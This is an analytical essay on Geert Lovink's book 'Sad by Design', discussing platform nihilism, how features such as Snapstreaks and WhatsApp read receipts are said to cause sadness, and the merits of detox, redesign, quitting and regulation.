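# Geert Lovink's "Sad by Design": platform nihilism and digital sadness

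## The book, its author and the meaning of platform nihilism

*Sad by Design: On Platform Nihilism* (2019) is a book of cultural criticism by the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink about the mood of people who use social media. Lovink argues that the way companies design the apps causes a mild, recurrent sadness, and that users who understand this stay anyway because leaving on their own is futile. "Platform nihilism" is his name for the condition of these users, who expect nothing from the platforms but keep using them.

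### The author and his earlier work

Lovink earned his first degrees, in social and political sciences, from the University of Amsterdam in 1984 and a doctorate from the University of Melbourne in 2002, according to Untold Magazine's *Capitalism, War, and the Violence of Digital Platforms*. In between he became an internet critic, writing about the internet roughly as others write about film or literature. He says he decided to become a media theorist in 1987, the year he bought his first PC. His models were the Germans Klaus Theweleit, who wrote a psychoanalytic study of right-wing militiamen in the years after the First World War, and Friedrich Kittler, who traced modern media back to military technology.

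Lovink set up the Institute of Network Cultures at Amsterdam's university of applied sciences in 2004. The research centre holds conferences, publishes books and links researchers in networks. He also taught new media at the University of Amsterdam until 2012 and held a chair in media theory at the European Graduate School from 2007 to 2017 (Blue Labyrinths, *The End of the Internet*, 2023).

Lovink counts *Sad by Design* as the sixth of his "internet chronicles". The earlier volumes follow the internet through successive phases: *Dark Fiber* (2002), *My First Recession* (2003) on the aftermath of the dot-com crash, *Zero Comments* (2007) on blogging, *Networks Without a Cause* (2012) and *Social Media Abyss* (2016). He has continued since, most recently with *Platform Brutality* (2025), which he discussed in *Interview with Geert Lovink about Platform Brutality* (de Angelis, 2026).

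### How the book came about

A good part of the book had appeared before. The first chapter is based on Lovink's *Overcoming Internet Disillusionment* (2017) and the second on his *On the Social Media Ideology* (2016), both essays in the art magazine *e-flux journal*. The title essay, now chapter 4, came out in German in *Lettre International* in December 2018 and in English in the online magazine *Eurozine* in January 2019. In a radio interview with Huber, Lovink described it as "kind of a book within a book". An Italian edition of the whole book followed in late March, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Just out* (2019). Pluto Press published the 192-page English edition in May in Digital Barricades, a series on digital politics.

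The book has an introduction and ten chapters. The opening chapters deal with disillusion, ideology, distraction and sadness. Lovink then turns to theory, with one chapter on what a platform is and another on technological violence. He goes on to discuss selfies, masks and memes. In the last chapter, he asks whether the commons, meaning resources that a community owns and runs together, could offer a way out.

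Lovink explains the title as a cross between three existing phrases. "Addiction by design" comes from the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied how the makers of Las Vegas slot machines keep gamblers playing. "Distraction by design" comes from James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a critic of the industry's competition for attention. "Privacy by design" comes from Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, and means that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start. In all three phrases, designers build in the outcome, whether good or bad, and Lovink makes the same claim about sadness.

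### A method without measurement

The introduction and the first four chapters each open with a paragraph of quotations and found slogans, including "Do Not Feed the Platforms" from a T-shirt. The text then mixes philosophy, journalism, novels, films, remarks by friends and descriptions of habits that most smartphone owners will recognise. Lovink ran no surveys or experiments, and appeals instead to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom researchers studying a culture start with their own interpretations of what people are up to and only then put them in order.

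Lovink complains that internet researchers have fallen into "the big data trap", where they map user behaviour and produce attractive diagrams but no longer ask why people behave as they do. He wants them to return to effects that nobody can compute. He also wants to avoid looking down on users, so he writes "we" nearly throughout. The pronoun calls for some caution, since he had given up Facebook in 2010, according to the author's note to *This Is Why We Cry* (2019), an excerpt in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*.

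This kind of method can make a reader see a familiar habit differently, but it cannot establish how common the habit is or what causes it. Lovink makes claims about both, for instance that sadness is the default state of "the online billions". He is modest about the book's practical use, telling Huber that it tries to be a witness to the present situation and that anyone who took it as the starting point for a political strategy would get nowhere.

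### From media to platforms

Companies, consultants and critics all use the word "platform", but for different purposes. Lovink borrows the economist Nick Srnicek's short definition of platforms as digital infrastructures that let two or more groups interact. Facebook connects users with advertisers, and YouTube connects both with the people who make the videos. Lovink adds that the operator sets the terms of the exchange through software that the participants cannot inspect, and profits from the data they leave behind.

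The operator watches engagement most closely, meaning the clicks, time spent and return visits that it can measure and try to increase. Engagement measures activity, so a user who returns ten times in an evening out of worry counts as much as one who returns ten times with pleasure. Lovink's argument about design depends on this failure to distinguish between them.

Lovink contrasts the platform with two older ideas: "media", which dominated the discussion in the 1980s, and "networks", which dominated it in the 1990s and 2000s, when activists and artists like himself still hoped to shape the internet. Platforms took over after the financial crisis of 2008. In the interview with Huber he singles out 2011, when protesters from Cairo to New York organised through social media and a wider public first understood how Facebook and Google made their money. He also describes a loss that users could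 feel directly. They could alter a good deal of their surroundings on a blog or on Myspace, but on the current platforms they can change only the content, because the company needs a uniform environment to compare the data and sell it.

### The root of the term in blogging

The term "platform nihilism" is prominent on the cover, but Lovink does not define it in the introduction or in the chapters on disillusion, ideology, distraction and sadness, where he builds the case for it. He did not define it when he talked to Huber about the book either. In the abstract of *Sad by Design* in his university's research catalogue, boredom is "the first stage of overcoming 'platform nihilism'", so it is at least a condition that people can get out of. The only more precise account is in his earlier writing on blogs, which he says the book continues.

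In March 2006 Lovink gave a lecture in Berlin on why people called bloggers cynics and nihilists. It became an essay, *Blogging, the nihilist impulse*, which *Eurozine* published in English in January 2007, and then the opening chapter of *Zero Comments*. Lovink used "nihilism" more narrowly than philosophers, who usually mean the view that life has no meaning or that no values hold. He called bloggers nihilists because they had "stopped believing in the media", meaning that they no longer granted newspapers and broadcasters the authority to say what mattered. In *Interview with Geert Lovink*, he explained the literal sense of the word to an Italian journalist, Bruno (2007), saying that bloggers represent nobody but themselves and so "zero out" the central institutions that used to supply meaning, from the Pope to the press.

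He rather liked this, calling it a nihilism of strength and distinguishing it from the weakness of pessimism. But the essay already had a gloomier strand. The mass media kept functioning despite every prophecy of their end, and people who were tired of being talked down to had nowhere else to go. Lovink saw this stalemate as the cause of nihilism.

By 2019 the gloomier strand had taken over. The bloggers of 2006 had lost faith in television and newspapers, but they had a new medium to move to. Facebook and Instagram users have lost faith in the new medium itself, and they say so on the same platforms, where their posts count as engagement.

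### Exposure, indifference and continued use

Lovink begins with scandals in which journalists and whistleblowers expose what the platform companies do, the public takes notice, and people keep using the platforms as before. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The story broke in March 2018, and he observes a "rapid return to normal". He signed off the manuscript that October, so he was judging the consequences after about seven months, and he gives no figures on how many people left or cut down. The claim is plausible as a description of what most users did, but he offers very little evidence for a general law that exposure achieves nothing.

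Lovink thinks the internet's multiplication of sources and points of view, which its admirers welcomed as diversity of opinion, has reached a nihilistic "zero point". Readers suspect each item of being somebody's self-promotion, and the items no longer add up to knowledge. Readers become indifferent, and it no longer matters whether they accept a given report, reject it or take it apart. He draws on the researcher danah boyd, who asked after the 2016 US election whether media literacy had backfired, with pupils learning to distrust sources but not how to weigh evidence.

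In the 2017 version of the chapter, Lovink wrote that the piling up of meanings could lead to either critical insight or indifference. In the book, only indifference remains. He reports no new evidence for the change, and it looks more like growing pessimism on his part than a finding.

Indifference to information would not by itself explain why people keep using services they distrust, since they might just as easily drift away. Lovink draws on an old Marxist debate about ideology to explain how someone can know about manipulation and still take part in it.

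### Social media as ideology

Lovink applies an idea from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek to social media feeds. Žižek argues that people under an ideology know what they do, but they do it anyway. In the older Marxist view, by contrast, ideology is false belief, so people serve a system because they misunderstand it and will stop once somebody explains it to them. In Lovink's account, users know that Facebook's algorithm selects what they see, that the apps tend to show them what they already agree with, and that advertisements follow them, and they go on swiping.

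Lovink calls this state "enlightened false consciousness", a phrase from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, as he had acknowledged in the blogging essay. That essay describes a cynic as someone who sticks to principles he no longer believes in and is miserable because of it. Lovink was slower to come round to Žižek. At the start of *Zero Comments* he had announced that he would avoid "cultural analysis Žižek-style".

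Lovink draws on Louis Althusser, the French Marxist of the 1960s and 1970s, to explain how people come to take part in social media. Althusser held that ideology works by addressing people, a process he called interpellation. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and the passer-by who turns round becomes a subject of the law by accepting that the call was meant for him. Lovink argues that on social media the sign-up page is the equivalent of this call. Newcomers must first choose a username and password and fill in a profile, and within minutes they are sharing and commenting as if they had always done so. The company needs the profile to target advertising, and a person without one does not exist as a user on the platform.

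Lovink concedes that Althusser's concept is an imperfect fit. Althusser was thinking of the state, including its schools and churches, and calling Facebook an "ideological state apparatus" sounds odd when people associate ideology with the market. Lovink also finds the concept slightly authoritarian. He keeps it because the platforms are themselves centralised and users cannot reprogram them.

The link between Althusser and software comes from the media theorist Wendy Chun, who argued in a 2004 essay that software works like ideology. An operating system shows its user a desktop, folders and a recycling bin, although the machine has only transistors. Users know that the folders are not real folders, but treat them as if they were because they could not use the computer otherwise. In Chun's account, the illusion lies in what people do rather than in what they believe. Lovink extends the point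 to Facebook's "Friends". Users may know that most of the people on the list are not their friends, and still accept requests, check who has responded and feel slighted when nobody has.

If this is right, scandals change so little because they correct beliefs that were never what kept people on the platforms. But Lovink wavers on how much users understand. In the same passage of the 2016 essay, and again in the book, he writes both that we are less and less aware of how ideology rules us and that we know very well what we are doing. Both can be true only if users know that the platforms steer them but don't know how. That is a reasonable position, but it means that explanation and disclosure could do more than his pessimism implies.

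Lovink also gives a plainer reason for staying on the platform: everyone who counts is there, and deleting an account means "social suicide". People who stay for that reason need not be in the grip of any ideology. They have weighed leaving against staying. If they stay only because their friends are there, they should be willing to leave once their friends do, whereas many would stay even then if the daily routine of checking and responding is what holds them. Lovink uses both explanations, often on the same page, and does not try to separate them.

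## How apps are said to produce sadness

Lovink thinks that staying on the platforms gives people a recurrent low mood, which he calls technological sadness. A user checks for the tenth time what somebody wrote on Instagram, feels miserable, puts the phone away, and soon picks it up again. In chapter 4 of *Sad by Design*, he distinguishes this mood from older, heavier ones, then looks for its sources in the features of four well-known apps.

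### A short mood in constant company

Ancient writers attributed melancholy to the mixture of fluids in the body. Kierkegaard, as Lovink reads him, took it out of medicine and made it the foundation of human life in a godless society. Both had in mind a person who has withdrawn from company and has time to brood. Technological sadness, by contrast, comes over people while dozens of others are talking to them. A melancholic cannot let go of the past, but phone users have no time to mourn anything because something new is already on the screen. In the interview with Huber, Lovink spoke of "minuscule moments of almost-reflection", when the user pauses and might begin to think about what is wrong, but the next message interrupts.

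Lovink also insists that this mood is not depression or burnout. He compares it to boredom, which is not a medical condition either, though he adds that people can turn anything into one. He wrote the passage with William Styron's memoir of depression in mind, out of respect for people with severe depression. A term like "techno-depression" would therefore overstate his claim, since someone could feel this dip in mood several times a day and still be healthy.

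Lovink's wording makes it harder to distinguish this sadness from more serious distress. He calls it a "temporary dip", but also "a chronic background condition" and a continuous state of mind. These descriptions are compatible if each episode is short but the next follows so soon that the sadness seems continuous. But he also lists severe experiences, such as panic attacks and self-violence, among its "neighboring feelings".

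In *From Historical Melancholia to Technology-Induced Sadness* (2019), the architect and researcher Hande Tombaz questioned this distinction. She told Lovink that the sadness he described sounded much like melancholy, and that what people go through on social media looked to her more like a depressive state. Lovink replied that this sadness was "an indifferent micro-feeling", flat and mild, and that depression, stress and burnout were much heavier. He added that people would have called those illnesses melancholia a century or two ago. His contrasts with melancholy and with depression are therefore to some extent the same. He also said "We are not sick", objecting to the treatment of young people as patients.

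This restates the distinction but offers no test, such as how long the mood lasts or whether it keeps a person from working, for telling a passing dip from the start of something worse. In the same interview, Lovink says that people whose self-image breaks down online become "angry or depressed". Tombaz also asked whether someone absorbed in a phone was isolated in much the way Kierkegaard's melancholic was. Lovink called it a failed isolation, in which people are lonely without being alone, and treated the matter as settled, citing the growing number of people who live by themselves. Those figures show a social change, but they don't measure how people feel after closing Instagram.

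### From ranking to the next session

Lovink traces this sadness to what he calls "social reality", a play on "virtual reality". He means that phone and psyche have fused so closely that people see themselves and each other through the apps. Likes and follower counts give everyone a public rank, and most people rank low compared with someone else.

Lovink relies mainly on Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer whose book *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018) has a chapter on unhappiness. After his own sessions, Lanier noticed a hollow feeling and a fear of rejection that seemed to come from nowhere. He attributed this to having a program count his friends and compare the total with other people's, while strangers judged him in passing. He found this "structurally humiliating", and concluded that he was unhappy because he had no space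 to invent himself without constant judgement. His account supports Lovink's case because the software affected him even though he is successful and knows how it works. But it is one man's experience, and he already disliked the industry's business model.

Ranking creates a gap between the status people display and the lives they lead. The apps encourage users to promote themselves, and doing so makes this gap more noticeable. Lovink calls sadness the mirror image of this self-promotion. The session then wears users out, and their mood drops the moment they stop. In his example, someone has failed to get a date, bought a ticket and watched a few videos, and is left drained and socially awkward.

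The sequence then repeats. Lovink says the user puts the phone aside out of a wish for "anti-experience", a desire to feel less for a while, an idea he borrows from the essayist Mark Greif. But the others are still talking, and the user dislikes being left out of a world they still want to live in. When a message comes in, the user answers it, the ranking starts again, and the company records another visit.

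This explanation combines two causes, ranking and exhaustion, either of which could operate without the other. If ranking causes the sadness, people with few followers should feel worse than people with many who spend the same time online. If exhaustion causes it, long sessions should make popular users feel low as well. Lovink does not choose between them. He also does not show that the low mood brings people back, since they might return out of boredom or because a friend has written. The only research finding he cites on the link between phones and unhappiness is in a note quoting the psychologist Jean Twenge's observation that teenagers with above-average screen time are more likely to be unhappy.

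### YouTube, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Tinder

Lovink's first example is people who make YouTube videos. He says the site's ranking favours channels that publish often and hold their viewers' attention, so a creator who takes even a day off drops in the ranking at once. Many work from their own apartments with little or no crew, and their subject is their own life, so they can hardly take time off from it. He relies on a June 2018 *Polygon* article by Julia Alexander, which documented burnout and panic attacks among YouTube's top creators. One of them, the 19-year-old Elle Mills, had asked why she was so unhappy when this was all she had ever wanted. KQED's *YouTube Stars are Burning Out Under the Pressure to Stay Popular*, which features Mills, also includes creators who find it risky to take time off.

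In late 2019, YouTube disputed that the penalty existed. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told creators that her staff had examined six years of data on millions of channels and found that, on average, channels had more views when they returned from a break than right before it. This is evidence against an automatic drop after a single day, but it isn't conclusive, because an average over millions of channels is weak evidence about people who make a living from theirs, and creators may well take breaks when their views are already falling. Wojcicki also confirmed that some creators felt unable to stop, and fear of the penalty keeps them working whether or not it exists.

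A more awkward problem is that the example involves burnout and panic attacks, which Lovink has just told his readers not to confuse with sadness. Mills, with more than a million followers, was also near the top of the ranking.

Snapstreaks fit his account much better. Snapchat users send each other photos and videos called snaps, and a fire emoji next to a friend's name shows that the two have exchanged them every day. *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Snap, Inc* (2026), a consumer protection complaint by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, describes how streaks work. A streak begins after more than three days with at least one snap a day, Snapchat sends a warning when almost 24 hours have passed without one, and users who lose a streak can pay to restore it. The feature rewards daily contact regardless of what the friends send. It can cause sadness because teenagers take a streak's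 length as proof of friendship. A few days without a phone can end a streak built up over months, and the friend may take offence. Lovink's sources are an explainer on *Bustle* and a 2017 *Business Insider* article by Taylor Lorenz, for which teenagers described their streaks. This is thin evidence, but the feature's rules are simple enough that readers can follow the argument from them alone.

On WhatsApp, two grey ticks next to a message mean it has reached the recipient's phone, and they turn blue once the recipient has opened it. Before the blue ticks, a sender who got no answer could assume the recipient had not seen the message. Now the sender knows the recipient has read it and chosen not to reply, or at least not yet. The ticks put pressure on recipients to answer quickly and give senders a reason to keep opening the app. Recipients can read in airplane mode to avoid detection, or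 switch the blue ticks off, though Lovink says WhatsApp then punishes them by withholding information about when their contacts were last online.

Lovink writes of "mass anxiety", but his evidence is an answer on the question site Quora, a blogger's complaint and a page of technical tips. These show that the ticks upset some people, but not whether this is common. He concedes that the ticks can be useful, for instance to someone who learns early that a new partner is not worth the trouble. The distress in this example also comes from waiting, not from likes or followers. He discusses waiting elsewhere in the chapter, where he writes that the apps measure exactly how long one's friends have been silent.

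Tinder users swipe right on profiles they like, and when two people pick each other, the app announces a match with a small celebration. Because this reward comes before anyone has written a word, a user can collect matches for an ego boost and never meet anybody. Some users like the other person but send nothing because every opening line seems stupid. This comes from another *Bustle* article, by Suzannah Weiss, on why people ignore their matches.

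Lovink's longest testimony in this part is an email from Sherlyn, a woman in Singapore who felt "at once gutted and hopeful" on the dating site OkCupid and had never met anyone she chatted with there. One man complained that her questions about his work sounded like a job interview, and he grossly insulted her after she defended herself and suggested that he move on. The story is sad, but it happened on a different service, and Lovink does not identify any feature of OkCupid that made the man abusive or made her afraid of rejection, a fear people had long before dating apps. Of the four examples, this one is the weakest evidence that an interface produces sadness.

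### What "by design" can mean

Just before he turns to WhatsApp, Lovink calls the evidence that sadness is designed "overwhelming". "Designed" can mean at least three things. Companies may intend the sadness, because sad users come back. They may want only engagement but knowingly accept the sadness that comes with it. Or they may have built the features for other reasons without anyone foreseeing the effect.

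Lovink's own statements point in all three directions. He writes that the YouTubers' exhaustion is "collapse coded in by developers under the supervision of senior engineers", which sounds intentional. According to the publisher's description, quoted by the Institute of Network Cultures, the "highs and lows of melancholy" are coded into the platforms, although Lovink says the platforms have abolished melancholy. Yet earlier in the chapter he wants to get off the "determinist merry-go-round" on which critics end up blaming Silicon Valley for their misery, and in a note he calls sadness "an unexpected side effect of the social media business". He told Tombaz that code and interface design generate these moods, and a few sentences later that young people are sad about empty promises and shrinking opportunities, which no app designer is responsible for.

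None of the four examples shows that a company set out to make people sad. Lanier comes closest to alleging it. Lovink takes from him the idea that Google and Facebook look for personalised ways to make each user feel bad, but neither man cites a document or a witness from inside the companies. Paid restoration of streaks is the most suggestive case, because Snap, the company behind Snapchat, earns money directly when users pay to recover a lost streak. But Snap only needs users to care about their streaks, not to be sad. The comparison with the casino, from which Lovink partly took his title, fails for a similar reason. Makers of slot machines build them to keep people playing, but a platform gains from sadness only if it leads to another visit.

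There is much stronger evidence that companies knew about harm and carried on, and most of it became public after the book. Duffy's *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* reports on a court filing by school districts that quotes Meta researchers calling Instagram a drug and themselves "basically pushers". According to the same filing, Snapchat executives wrote of users who "have the Snapchat addiction". Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* adds a YouTube document on viewers who watch videos for a quick lift in mood and can become addicted. These documents make it hard to believe that nobody at the companies saw a problem, although the plaintiffs' lawyers picked the passages and a chat between researchers is not company policy. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General goes further and alleges that Snap "knows and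 intends" the addiction and the damage to young users' health. The public version of its complaint redacts what Snap's internal documents say about streaks.

The courts have so far dealt with addiction and injury to health, which are more serious than a passing low mood. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive, and a judge let the verdict stand in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Streaks were among the features at issue in a second case, for which jury selection began on 28 October (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*). Snap settled a few days later. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been due to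 testify (Bell, *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*, 2026), so the public lost a chance to hear him questioned under oath about what the company knew.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. This objection has some force in the case of YouTube, where the ranking decides which videos people see, but little in the case of streaks or blue ticks, which work the same way whatever the messages contain.

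Snapstreaks therefore support the view that the company foresaw the harm and tolerated it, although the best evidence is still an allegation. YouTube has known about creator burnout since 2019 at the latest, but nobody has shown that its engineers expected it when they built the ranking. Google now advises creators to set boundaries and check in with themselves once a week, which leaves the remedy to them. WhatsApp may have followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Lovink says it responded to rising anxiety with a list of reasons why a message might not have arrived, all harmless except that the recipient might have blocked the sender, but he doesn't show what its designers expected. He gives no evidence of what Tinder knew at any stage.

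A company may release a feature without expecting it to make users sad, and still keep it a few years later despite complaints. If this is what Lovink means, his remark that sadness is a side effect does not contradict his title. But his claim is then that companies design for engagement and tolerate the sadness, and only one or two of his examples support even this weaker claim.

### Sadness as protest

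If sadness is widespread and the companies tolerate it, users might try to use it against them. The Los Angeles artist Audrey Wollen had proposed something similar in her "Sad Girl Theory", which Lovink knows from interviews she gave in 2014 and 2015. Wollen argued that people picture political protest as masculine, like a riot or a street march. They therefore overlook a long history of girls who used their sorrow and even their self-destruction to disrupt the systems that dominated them. She wanted feminism to stop telling girls how much fun it is to be a girl, and said their pain could serve as a wedge "to jam that machinery".

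Lovink takes seriously the idea that sadness can be a weapon, but thinks the platforms have already made it harmless. A post about despair collects likes just as a holiday picture does. Wollen saw this problem too. She remarked that sadness had become "quippy" and asked when a group of friends had last got together and cried. Lovink's other example is the poet Melissa Broder, who joined Twitter in 2012 with an account called So Sad Today, where she compressed her anxieties into jokes of a line or two, and later turned it into a book of essays. He admires her honesty, and also takes her success as evidence that performing one's mental health in public has become a workable career strategy.

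Lovink's own definition gives him a further reason for doubt, though he does not spell it out. Wollen had in mind an articulate, informed sadness that takes time to reach, whereas the technological kind ends when the next message arrives. Lovink still has some hope for sadness that people share and act on. He told Tombaz that slowing down is a product people can buy, but that it might also turn into a strike. In the book he sides with the Italian design theorist Silvio Lorusso, who advises his "fellow imposters" to "stop smiling and coalesce" and wants workers to refuse compulsory enthusiasm together.

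## Detox, better design, quitting or collective action

Lovink wrote the book while the public was turning against the large technology companies, which journalists called the "techlash". In the introduction and first four chapters, he instead uses the words discontent and disenchantment. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had built the services. Lovink quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, who described the site as a "social-validation feedback loop" that exploits a weakness in human psychology. Justin Rosenstein, the inventor of the Like button, compared Snapchat with heroin. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, said that social media were tearing society apart and told people to "take a hard break".

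Lovink expects little from such confessions. They confirm what users already suspect, and once people see through one way of holding their attention, marketing departments look for another. He saw most users carry on as before after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He also noticed that when critics object to companies using behavioural science to manipulate people, self-mastery courses tend to recycle the objections as tips before long. Palihapitiya's advice fits this pattern, since it leaves users to protect themselves from something he helped build.

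### Digital detox

The usual form of this advice is the digital detox, a planned period with little or no use of phones or social media. Its advantage is that people can start today, without waiting for a company or a parliament to act. Lovink reports a favourable case from the Dutch writer Hans Schnitzler, whose students in Amsterdam had withdrawal symptoms and then discovered the pleasure of walking through a park without taking pictures for Instagram. But Lovink wonders how long the effect lasts, and whether anyone should be satisfied with ten per cent less time on a device.

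Miriam Rasch, a media philosopher and Geert Lovink's colleague at the Institute of Network Cultures, thinks detox treats only the symptoms. She argues that companies distract people so badly that they protest, and the market then offers them detox and other kinds of self-discipline, which make companies more money. She compares a trip to the woods without a phone to the carrot in front of a donkey. In her view, the walkers believe they are acting freely, but they serve a system that pushes them to be more efficient and productive. She takes this idea from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that the market now controls people through their own minds.

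In a December 2017 email to Lovink, the media scholar Michael Dieter disagreed, arguing that it was too easy to dismiss retreats as a neoliberal trick. People often react strongly to even a short disconnection. Dieter took this as a sign that they need shared practices and a different environment, because he doubted that individuals could fight distraction alone. But he did not recommend pure abstinence, which he said could strengthen the habits people want to lose.

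Rasch shows who profits from detox, but detox can suit an employer and still help the person who takes it up. She proposes instead that people become aware of their attention and decide for themselves what deserves it. She calls this politicising distraction, yet each person does it alone, and it is similar to the self-discipline she objects to. Dieter, who defends the retreats, is closer to Lovink's collective remedy. *Eurozine*'s shorter version of *Distraction and its Discontents* keeps Rasch's argument that detox only fights the symptoms but omits her alternative.

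Lovink's better objection is that some people are freer to disconnect than others. He describes an elite that leaves its online presence to personal assistants, while most people juggle long commutes and several jobs. Many employers expect them to be available at any hour, so going offline can be risky. He adds that occasional breaks don't threaten the companies, which see a yearly trip off the grid to the Burning Man festival as compatible with countless visits to Facebook. This is convincing about detox as recreation, but some people disconnect for other reasons. Natale and Treré (2020) describe activists who promote a "data detox" to warn the public about the threats social media pose, which is close to what Lovink himself wants.

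### "Backlash by design"

If individuals cannot manage alone, companies could change their products for everybody. This is the idea behind "time well spent", a slogan that the former Google designer Tristan Harris popularized for technology that respects its users' time. In May 2018 Google announced an Android dashboard that would show people how often and how long they used each app, and let them set limits and silence the phone at bedtime. YouTube introduced reminders to take a break. Such changes don't require a retreat or a new law, and they can reach people who would never read a book about their phone habits.

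Lovink calls this "backlash by design". Google foresaw users' discontent and responded before they could organise resistance. He explains the company's motive with a theory of "peak data", modelled on peak oil. He suggests that companies know so much about their users that further details pollute the profiles and lower their value. Google therefore collects less out of self-interest, but tells the public it does so for their wellbeing.

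He offers almost no evidence for the theory. He cites only the consultancy Gartner's decision to drop big data from its chart of hyped technologies in 2015, but the chart tracks the industry's expectations, not the value of a profile. He also notes that Google removed none of Android's tracking functions, which would be odd if the company wanted less data. His criticism would be stronger without the theory. The dashboard leaves users to enforce their own limits, and Google still earns its money from advertising.

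In an April 2025 interview with Adam Sudewo, Lovink refused to discuss an "ethical" redesign because he thought the AI industry had compromised the word, but he considered functional and neutral communication systems entirely possible. His examples were texting and email, which he said had nothing emotional about them. In the book, however, he describes waiting for an answer to a text message as "long and painful". A different business model could remove rankings and advertisements, but people would still wait for each other's replies. His more useful suggestion in the interview is to keep personal messages, general information and payments strictly apart, because he thinks mixing them makes the apps irresistible.

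### Quitting and social hoovering

Jaron Lanier recommends quitting in *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*. People who leave no longer have a follower count to worry about, and they stop giving the company visits. Lanier asks why people should have to accept manipulation by a third party in order to connect with each other. Lovink agrees with much of Lanier's diagnosis but calls leaving "persistently futile".

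When people try to quit, the platforms suck them back in with promised improvements that never materialise. Lovink calls this "social hoovering", after the vacuum cleaner. Someone goes silent for a while, then wants to know about an event, an ex or a quarrel among old friends, and returns. Lovink also blames the network effect, by which a service becomes more useful as more people join it, so everyone who stays makes it harder for the others to leave.

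A note in the longer web version of *Distraction and its Discontents* gives an example of what people can miss by staying off Facebook. Caroline Nevejan, the City of Amsterdam's chief science officer, did not check the site. When somebody in her neighbourhood died, the announcement appeared on Facebook, nobody phoned her, and she missed the funeral. She told Lovink that she accepted such "collateral damage" and would postpone joining for as long as she could. Lovink also knows from his own departure from Facebook that leaving is possible but has drawbacks.

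"Social hoovering" has two causes that call for different remedies. Companies send the reminders and set the other traps, which a regulator could forbid. But friends supply the news and invitations, and a person who leaves will keep missing these until the friends move too or can reach that person from another service. In a 2013 essay for e-flux, Lovink described the assumption that "a silent exodus of the multitudes" would eventually follow the few who quit, as had happened with MySpace and the Dutch network Hyves. He had some hope of this and thought it might be inevitable in the long run, but by 2018 he had concluded that users no longer moved from platform to platform in swarms.

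### Regulation and the claim that nothing changes

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov considered a call to delete Facebook about as realistic as a call to delete roads. He wanted a "New Deal" for data and told Europe to wake up. The comparison implies that individuals cannot opt out of infrastructure, so public authorities have to decide who controls it and on what terms. Lovink quotes Morozov's tweet but does not discuss how a New Deal for data would work, and he is impatient with such proposals. After listing another author's fixes, including antitrust regulation and open platforms, he remarks that the agency needed to carry them out "seems hamstrung".

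Lovink has since become more pessimistic about legal remedies. In September 2019 he told Tombaz that fundamental change was impossible unless antitrust measures quickly split up the giants, but that regulation alone would not be enough. In 2025 he told Sudewo that proposals for regulation and reform had been dead "for a good decade", a period that includes his own call for antitrust. He argued that the European Union can punish platforms but cannot force them to reform, and that judges "do not have a hacker army to enforce their will". He also said the EU works so slowly that it always deals with dead issues.

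Lovink had put his scepticism more bluntly in the book's introduction, writing that people leak data and blow whistles, "yet nothing changes". This was a fair description of the first months after Cambridge Analytica, but it no longer holds. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube is one consequence, although Meta has appealed and damages for one plaintiff do not change how feeds are designed. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the American lawsuits have also quoted the companies' internal documents, so exposure has had an effect once lawyers could use it in court.

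An earlier European case bears directly on Lovink's claim that the EU cannot force reform. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. The European Commission feared the rewards were addictive and opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme throughout the EU, and in August, less than four months after opening proceedings, the Commission made the promise binding. But the scheme was new and minor, and TikTok's main feed did not change.

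Australia has taken a different approach by requiring the major platforms, since December 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The law does not change the platforms' design, but it addresses the network effect, because a whole age group is supposed to leave at once and no child has to be the only one missing. The state is trying to organise the collective departure that Lovink thought users could not bring about. But it offers children no alternative, and a ban on accounts is very different from the self-organisation he has in mind.

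None of these measures depended on angry users closing their accounts. Even if Lovink is right that scandals rarely drive people away, his conclusion that they have no effect does not follow.

### The addiction metaphor

Lovink sees the problem as "our collective inability to enforce change", and thinks willpower has little to do with it. He therefore wants critics to avoid any solution based on the metaphor of addiction, which turns users into patients to be treated one at a time. In the 2013 essay he had a more practical objection. Addicts are supposed to withdraw completely, but many users cannot do so without endangering their social and economic position.

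Yet Lovink keeps using the vocabulary of addiction. He calls dopamine "the metaphor of our age", writes of "our addictions" and of going cold turkey, and took part of his title from a study of gambling. In a note in *Tristes por diseño*, the Spanish edition of the book, Lovink (2019) discusses the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who denies that technology works like a drug. Lovink does not side with Ferguson. He regards the dispute as a statistical war between psychologists, and says his only concern is that everyday language should not become medical. His usage is defensible if the words describe how scrolling feels and do not diagnose anyone.

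Lovink may have misjudged the political use of the addiction metaphor, however. In the American lawsuits, plaintiffs have used it to shift the blame from users' weak will to the companies. It has done more there to hold the companies to account than his own term, sadness, which would be unlikely to support a claim for damages.

### Boredom, the public stack and the commons

Lovink advises readers to bet on "the horse called boredom" because he expects Silicon Valley to lose its war for attention some day and its advertising income to decline. After this stage, according to the publisher's summary of his book, people can organise to disrupt the data extraction industries. But Lovink also writes that people look at their phones to relieve boredom, and boredom with one platform may only send them to the next. He told Sudewo that young people had moved from Facebook to Instagram, which has the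 same owner, and later to TikTok.

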